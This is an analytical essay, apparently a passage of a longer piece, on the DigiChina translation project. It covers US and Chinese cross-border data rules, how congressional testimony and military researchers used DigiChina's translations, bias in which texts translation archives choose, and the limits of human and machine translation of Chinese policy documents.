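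Although fewer companies now need approval, enforcement has become stricter. As of June 2025, Morrison Foerster knew of no penalties under the transfer rules. A year later, cross-border transfers were one of three enforcement priorities, according to *China intensifies its enforcement of data protection* (Luo, 2026). Yan Luo, a lawyer at Covington & Burling who co-wrote the de-risking study, reports that regulators now check whether a company's actual transfers stay within the approved scope.

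### The same treatment for Washington

*Mapping U.S.–China Data De-Risking*, published on February 29, 2024, describes American and Chinese policies in the same format. It has 12 US entries and nine Chinese ones. Each explains what a measure means and, in nearly every case, gives its current status. The study updates part of DigiChina's 2020 map of "decoupling". The word "de-risking" in its title comes from the Biden administration, which used it for measures short of a complete break.

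U.S. rules had some similar problems. The Commerce Department had been able to block technology deals involving "foreign adversaries" since 2019, but broad definitions made this power hard to use, and officials had done little with it. Sacks and her colleagues noticed that the 2023 final rule, unlike the 2021 interim rule, did not cover companies merely under an adversary's "coercive influence". They took this to mean that the department might concentrate on companies headquartered in China.

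The newest entry was an executive order that President Biden had issued the day before. It created the first general power to restrict transfers of Americans' data to particular countries. The Justice Department proposed to cover large volumes of six kinds of data: certain personal identifiers, precise location, biometrics, human genomes, health and finance. As they had for China, Sacks and her co-authors listed open questions, including whether the rules would restrict people simply for being in a country of concern and whether the rules would stop a sophisticated spy agency.

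The study concluded that the two governments were still far apart but were at a moment of "slight convergence". China was easing its controls because they hurt the economy. The United States had withdrawn its support for free data flows in WTO negotiations in October 2023, six years after complaining there about China's restrictions. Both governments were trying to work out which data really affected national security.

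The Justice Department rejects such comparisons. It argues that the United States allows data to flow unless a particular deal poses a security risk, while China restricts exports by default, according to Geopolitechs' *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*. The description of China fit the 2022 Measures better than it fits the 2024 Provisions, which let companies export ordinary data on up to 100,000 people a year without any procedure. A clearer difference is that China's rules apply to transfers to any country, while the American rule names China and five others.

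That rule took effect on April 8, 2025 and has been in full force since that October, according to ComplexDiscovery (2026), which also reports several class action lawsuits. Thomson Reuters (2026) explains that the rule has two tiers. The first generally prohibits data brokers' sales of covered data to "covered persons", meaning people and companies with specified ties to the listed countries, and any deal that gives them bulk human genetic and similar biological data or samples. The second allows employment, vendor and investment agreements that give covered persons access to other covered data only if the American party meets security and compliance requirements.

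Medical research can fall under both countries' data rules. China has restricted foreign access to human genetic material and data since 2019, and the American rule now limits transfers from the United States to China. Morgan Lewis' *DOJ's Bulk Sensitive Personal Data Rule* (2026) reports that a House committee is investigating large drug companies' clinical trials in China. A company running one trial in both countries may have to satisfy both governments before its researchers can share results.

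Sacks was more critical of the American order in *Limiting Data Broker Sales in the Name of U.S. National Security* (Swire and Sacks, 2024), published the day the order came out. Swire and Sacks praised the order's goals but thought it could well be ineffective and might be counterproductive. She does not appear to have published a similar assessment of the final rule.

### Does close reading understate political discretion?

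Chinese officials can act in ways that their published rules give no reason to expect. The DiDi case is the clearest example. The CAC proposed the amendment that made foreign listings a ground for review only after it had opened its review of the company. DiDi had reportedly received a private warning to delay its New York listing.

A close reader of a rule may also miss who will apply it. In August 2017 the security company Recorded Future published *China's Cybersecurity Law Gives the Ministry of State Security Unprecedented New Powers*, which focused on a technology evaluation center and identified it as part of China's main foreign intelligence service. In his 2018 testimony, Webster called the same center "pseudo-governmental" and quoted one of its engineers as a moderate voice in a debate about Microsoft Windows. The engineer may well have been moderate, but a foreign company would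 want to know about the center's connection to intelligence.

Cory (2026), a trade policy specialist, argued more broadly in testimony to the same commission that China's data governance is a sustained, state-directed effort rather than a set of separate policies. Officials can share a goal and still argue about its cost, so his view is compatible with the disagreements that Sacks and her co-authors found. But it suggests that winning an argument over one draft may change less than it seems to.

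Sacks and her co-authors have acknowledged from the start that Chinese officials have discretion over the rules. The 2017 essay said that the rules left "ample room for political whim" in limiting market access. Later that year, Triolo and colleagues wrote that security reviews could consider any "other risks that could harm national security", which let the government interpret their scope however it wanted. Webster told the commission that formal law operates alongside "more opaque politics", and that regulators can use ambiguity to help or hurt whomever they choose. The October 2024 essay said that discretion limits how predictable the system can be.

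The remaining dispute is about how much weight the text of the rules deserves. It deserves a lot for ordinary business data. After the CAC changed its published thresholds in 2024, applications fell sharply. The text is a weaker guide once officials see a security threat, and newer documents leave them free to act. Beijing's 2026 list for the car industry describes many kinds of important data in detail, then adds any other data that the industry's regulators identify as important. Conventus Law reports that an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law now makes foreign parties liable for any activity that endangers China's cybersecurity. Previously, officials had to show that an attack on critical infrastructure had serious consequences.

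Discretion can also help companies. In June 2026 the Atlantic Council's *Balancing openness and control* found that China kept strict formal controls on health data while approvals, pilot programs and international cancer research were making exchanges more routine. The system was therefore more open than it appeared from the rules alone.

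## Who uses the work and how far it can be relied on

The Stanford Cyber Policy Center says DigiChina aims to serve policymakers, academics and people in the technology industry. Citations show that it reaches some of them, but a writer may cite DigiChina only because they needed an English text to link to. A citation is better evidence of influence when the writer's argument depends on the text. The best evidence would be a government decision that changed because of DigiChina's work, but none of the military and congressional records that mention the project shows one.

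### Government readers

The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research center on China's aerospace forces, recommends DigiChina as "of great use to the China research community" on a page in its *In Their Own Words* series. With DigiChina's permission, the institute reposted the translation of the 2017 AI plan, which it thought would particularly interest its readers. It also linked to nine other translations, five of which cover China's Cybersecurity Law and draft rules on data and network security. So the Air Force's China specialists had these texts at hand, but the page doesn't show what they did with them.

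In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Nigel Cory argued in April 2026 that China's data rules tightly restrict companies but leave the state free to take the data it wants. He relied on DigiChina's work for several steps in his argument.

| DigiChina's work | What Cory uses it to support |
|---|---|
| Translation of Xi Jinping's October 2021 speech on the digital economy | Xi treats data as a basic input to the economy, like land or labor |
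| Jamie Horsley's 2022 article on the CAC | The CAC is both a Party and a state body, so outsiders cannot tell whose policy a penalty reflects |
| Webster and Creemers's 2023 analysis of China's security review of the US chipmaker Micron | Security reviews are a discretionary tool of state power |
| The October 2024 essay by Sacks, Zeng and Webster | The 2024 transfer rules help smaller companies more than large ones and leave "important data" unclear |
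| A January 2026 thread in DigiChina's discussion group | The CAC is competing with the National Data Bureau, an agency that promotes the use of data |

Cory sometimes goes further than his source. He quotes Webster and Creemers as saying that China's legislators knew when they drafted the relevant laws that technology would develop rapidly, but he adds his own conclusion that this gives officials a standing excuse to change the rules. He also joins several passages of Xi's speech with ellipses and inserts "views data as" before a phrase about "a critical force" in the world economy, which in the speech describes the digital economy as a whole. The brackets show that Cory added something, but a reader has to open the translation to see what changed.

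Analysis of a new rule also goes out of date once officials begin to apply it, while a translation of the rule stays useful until the text changes. Cory, for example, repeats the October 2024 essay's doubts about the duty to identify "important data", although practice had moved in companies' favor by 2025.

The discussion thread suggests that DigiChina's specialists are more active than its few recent publications indicate. Four of them discussed a draft guideline on financial data within days of its release. But Cory doesn't link to the thread, so his readers can't check what the specialists wrote.

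His testimony is also only evidence, which the commission need not accept. Leland Miller, a commissioner who co-chaired the hearing, opened it by saying that Beijing identifies important data and "compels its companies to share such data with the state", according to the transcript, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026). This conflates the "important data" category, which mainly governs how companies protect and export data, with the state's power to demand data. That power comes from other provisions, such as the duty to cooperate under the National Intelligence Law, which Cory discusses separately.

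### Sacks's testimony to Congress

Sacks has taken DigiChina's work to Congress herself. In March 2019 she told a Senate subcommittee that limits on cross-border data transfer were among the top problems for American companies in China. The transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *China* (2023), includes her footnotes, so readers can see her sources.

In her testimony, Sacks quoted the Cybersecurity Law's storage requirement in DigiChina's translation and cited the project's 2017 essay on the draft transfer rules. She warned that one draft defined "important data" so broadly that it covered the economy, culture and technology. A 2018 DigiChina article she wrote with Jeff Ding and Triolo supported her point that China wanted a leading role in AI governance. China had hosted an international meeting on AI standards in Beijing and published a white paper calling for rules on ethics, privacy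 and safety. The most detailed part of her testimony, on more than 300 Chinese cybersecurity standards, came from her earlier research at CSIS.

Sacks also told the senators that a main reason the transfer rules were still unfinished was that Chinese companies with global ambitions had objected to them. She saw this as an opening for the United States, and wanted American negotiators in the trade talks then under way to ask Beijing to let more commercial data leave China and to revise standards that pressed companies to disclose source code.

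Josh Kallmer, who spoke for an association of 64 technology companies, agreed that the Chinese government was "not a monolith". But he thought its internal conflicts mainly produced contradictory rules, which agencies could enforce unevenly and use against foreign companies. The subcommittee's chairman, Dan Sullivan, doubted the value of any new Chinese promise. He recalled a 2003 meeting where a Chinese vice premier assured President Bush she would address intellectual property theft, and said the problem had since worsened.

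Sullivan and Kallmer spoke before Sacks, so neither was replying to her. Sullivan's objection is still a serious challenge to her argument, because officials who disagree about a rule may also fail to keep a bargain about it. Sacks herself did not expect a trade deal to solve everything. That May she told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that the risks from China's cybersecurity standards would probably remain even if Beijing made concessions.

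DigiChina's work played a smaller part in the May testimony, where only three of the 13 footnotes in Sacks's written statement cite it. Those three support her account of China's ambitions and the barriers to its market. Her advice on export controls came from elsewhere. She argued for a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for only a few technologies, and credited the phrase to former defense secretary Robert Gates. She would tighten controls on a technology if it was essential to the military, few experts outside the United States and like-minded countries understood it, and no country without similar controls produced it.

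The Biden administration later used the same phrase to describe its own technology controls. This is the closest link between Sacks's testimony and a government decision, but it is loose because she and Lorand Laskai had already used the phrase in *Foreign Affairs* in 2018, and the idea does not depend on reading any Chinese document.

At the May hearing Sacks also suggested that the two countries could work together on AI ethics. She cited a Chinese report on AI safety and ethics, released that week, as a sign that both were struggling with the same questions. The transcript, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Smart Competition* (2019), records very different views from some others at the hearing. Aaron Friedberg, a Princeton political scientist, thought the character of the Party's rule was the root of the problem and saw little chance of encouraging change in China or of stable cooperation.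 Michael McCaul, the committee's senior Republican, called the Party "a clear and growing threat".

Translations can show that Chinese officials and scholars discuss AI ethics, but not whether the discussion would restrain the security services. When Sacks described the mass surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang in both 2019 statements, she cited reporting by *The Wall Street Journal* and *The New York Times*, not Chinese policy documents.

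Sacks testified again in March 2020, at a Senate hearing on technology companies and Beijing. At the same hearing, the Department of Justice's *Dangerous Partners* (2020) warned about the risks of doing business with companies that foreign adversaries can control. In December 2021, Sacks told a Senate Finance subcommittee that she also advised corporate clients on China's technology policies (*Testimony of Samm Sacks*, 2021). She has often recommended freer data flows, which would benefit many companies. This is a good reason to check her analysis, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong, and readers of Chinese can check most of it against published texts.

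### Does the selection give a distorted picture?

An archive of accurate translations can still mislead, because its editors choose which documents to translate. A 2026 study in the translation journal *Babel*, *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, examined this problem in CSIS's archive, Interpret: China, but did not study DigiChina.

The study used 335 Chinese texts and their English translations, dating from 1979 to 2025. It combined computer analysis with close reading of particular words in context, and looked for patterns by genre, topic, author, source and CSIS's tags. It concluded that the archive shaped readers' view of China more by how it selected and presented texts than by changing their meaning. China appeared most often as a security competitor or a developing economy, with surges of material about Taiwan and military tensions.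 Many of the Chinese texts expressed grievance or urgency. Faithful translations often kept this tone, but CSIS's framing could change its point.

These results describe what CSIS published. To show that the picture is distorted, a study would also have to examine the Chinese writing that the editors passed over. A think tank that works on security may have good reasons to translate texts about security.

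CSIS's introduction to Xi's April 2025 speech on AI, on its digital technology page, shows the effect of framing. It mentions innovation, self-reliance and global standards, but not Xi's warning of "unprecedented risks and challenges". In DigiChina's forum on the session where Xi spoke, Scott Singer treated that warning as one of the most important parts. A reader who saw only CSIS's introduction would not know that the speech was also evidence about AI safety.

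The same objection could in principle be made against DigiChina, which is also based at an American institution, translates a small share of what China publishes, and adds its own analysis. But it tends to choose different material. Half of the ten texts on CSIS's page are by scholars and none is a law or regulation, while DigiChina has translated many laws and draft rules. A project on internet law can't skip a major new regulation as easily as it can skip a scholar's article.

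Rules can also mislead because they make the Chinese state look orderly and reveal little about what its police and intelligence services do in secret. DigiChina's forums help with framing by printing specialists' conflicting views side by side, but the editors still choose the document and the specialists.

Webster said he wanted to help people get past slogans such as "AI arms race", and he hoped researchers would use the work "regardless of their approaches or ideologies". Cory's testimony suggests they do, since he used DigiChina's work to make a much more hawkish argument than Sacks would. Translations from other sources can support such arguments too. FDD's *Protecting Americans’ Private Information from Hostile Foreign Powers* (2022), testimony to a Senate subcommittee, begins its case with Xi's statement that "whoever controls big data technologies will control the resources for development".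 But an editor who wants to correct slogans may prefer texts that complicate them, so the choice of texts could still be biased.

### Other translators and language models

Using several archives reduces the risk, and DigiChina already shares the work with other translators. Its October 2024 essay on data transfers relies on China Law Translate for a key text, and its 2025 forum on Xi's speech mostly used CSET's translation. Cory's footnotes give an idea of who translates what. He used DigiChina for Xi's 2021 speech, Interpret: China for part of a CAC book on Xi's thinking, China Law Translate for the rules on security reviews, and CSET for requirements for generative AI. He translated a 2022 policy on data markets himself. Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, covers Chinese writing about AI outside government, such as opinion articles and industry reports.

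This saves effort, but archives may translate the same Chinese term differently, as with CSET's "autonomously controllable" AI. A reader who searches for only one version will miss some relevant documents.

Language models can now translate almost any Chinese document into readable English at little cost. Zhang, Beard and colleagues (2026), in *Automated evaluation of LLMs for effective machine translation of Mandarin Chinese*, tested Google Translate, GPT-4, GPT-4o and DeepSeek on news articles and on modern and classical literature. They used software to compare the meaning and sentiment of each translation with the original, and an expert translator also assessed the results. The language models did well on news but were less consistent on literature, where cultural details, classical references and figures of speech still caused problems. Newer models are probably better, but the test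 did not focus on laws or regulations, where a single word can decide what a company must do.

An older issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, describes the kind of error that matters most. A professional translator gave Google Translate and ChatGPT an English sentence saying there was "limited evidence" that bilingual children learn to speak more slowly. In academic English, the phrase usually means the evidence is too weak to support the claim, but both translated it into Chinese as saying there was some evidence. The Chinese read smoothly, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. Current models may well handle this sentence correctly, but official Chinese also has many phrases whose meaning depends on the type of document.

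Sinocism, a newsletter about China, combines AI translation with human editing. Its translation of Li (2026), an article on translation in the age of AI, is labeled as translated by ChatGPT and edited by Sinocism, and has each Chinese paragraph below the English. The translation is clear and mostly close to the original, but the editors missed at least one mistake. In the English, the Bible is a "medieval religious scripture", but the Chinese is most naturally read as referring to the translation of the Bible in the Middle Ages. The translation also repeats Li's statement that the Rosetta Stone is more than 3,000 years old. It is about 2,200 years old, which an editor could have pointed out in a note.

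Human translators make mistakes too. DigiChina's translation of the 2017 AI plan, for example, repeats the phrase "natural disasters." Their main advantage now is knowledge of the subject. A specialist can recognize that *anquan* may mean safety or security, explain the choice, and tell readers whether a document is binding. A model can often do the same if someone asks, but a reader who doesn't know that a word is ambiguous is unlikely to ask.

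DigiChina's choice of documents is less of a problem now that readers can use machine translation to read the ones it left out. Readers still need to know that those documents exist and which ones officials take seriously. A machine translation is often enough for a general idea of what a document says. When an argument depends on one word or on a document's legal force, it is safer to compare the translation with the Chinese text and read what specialists have written about it.
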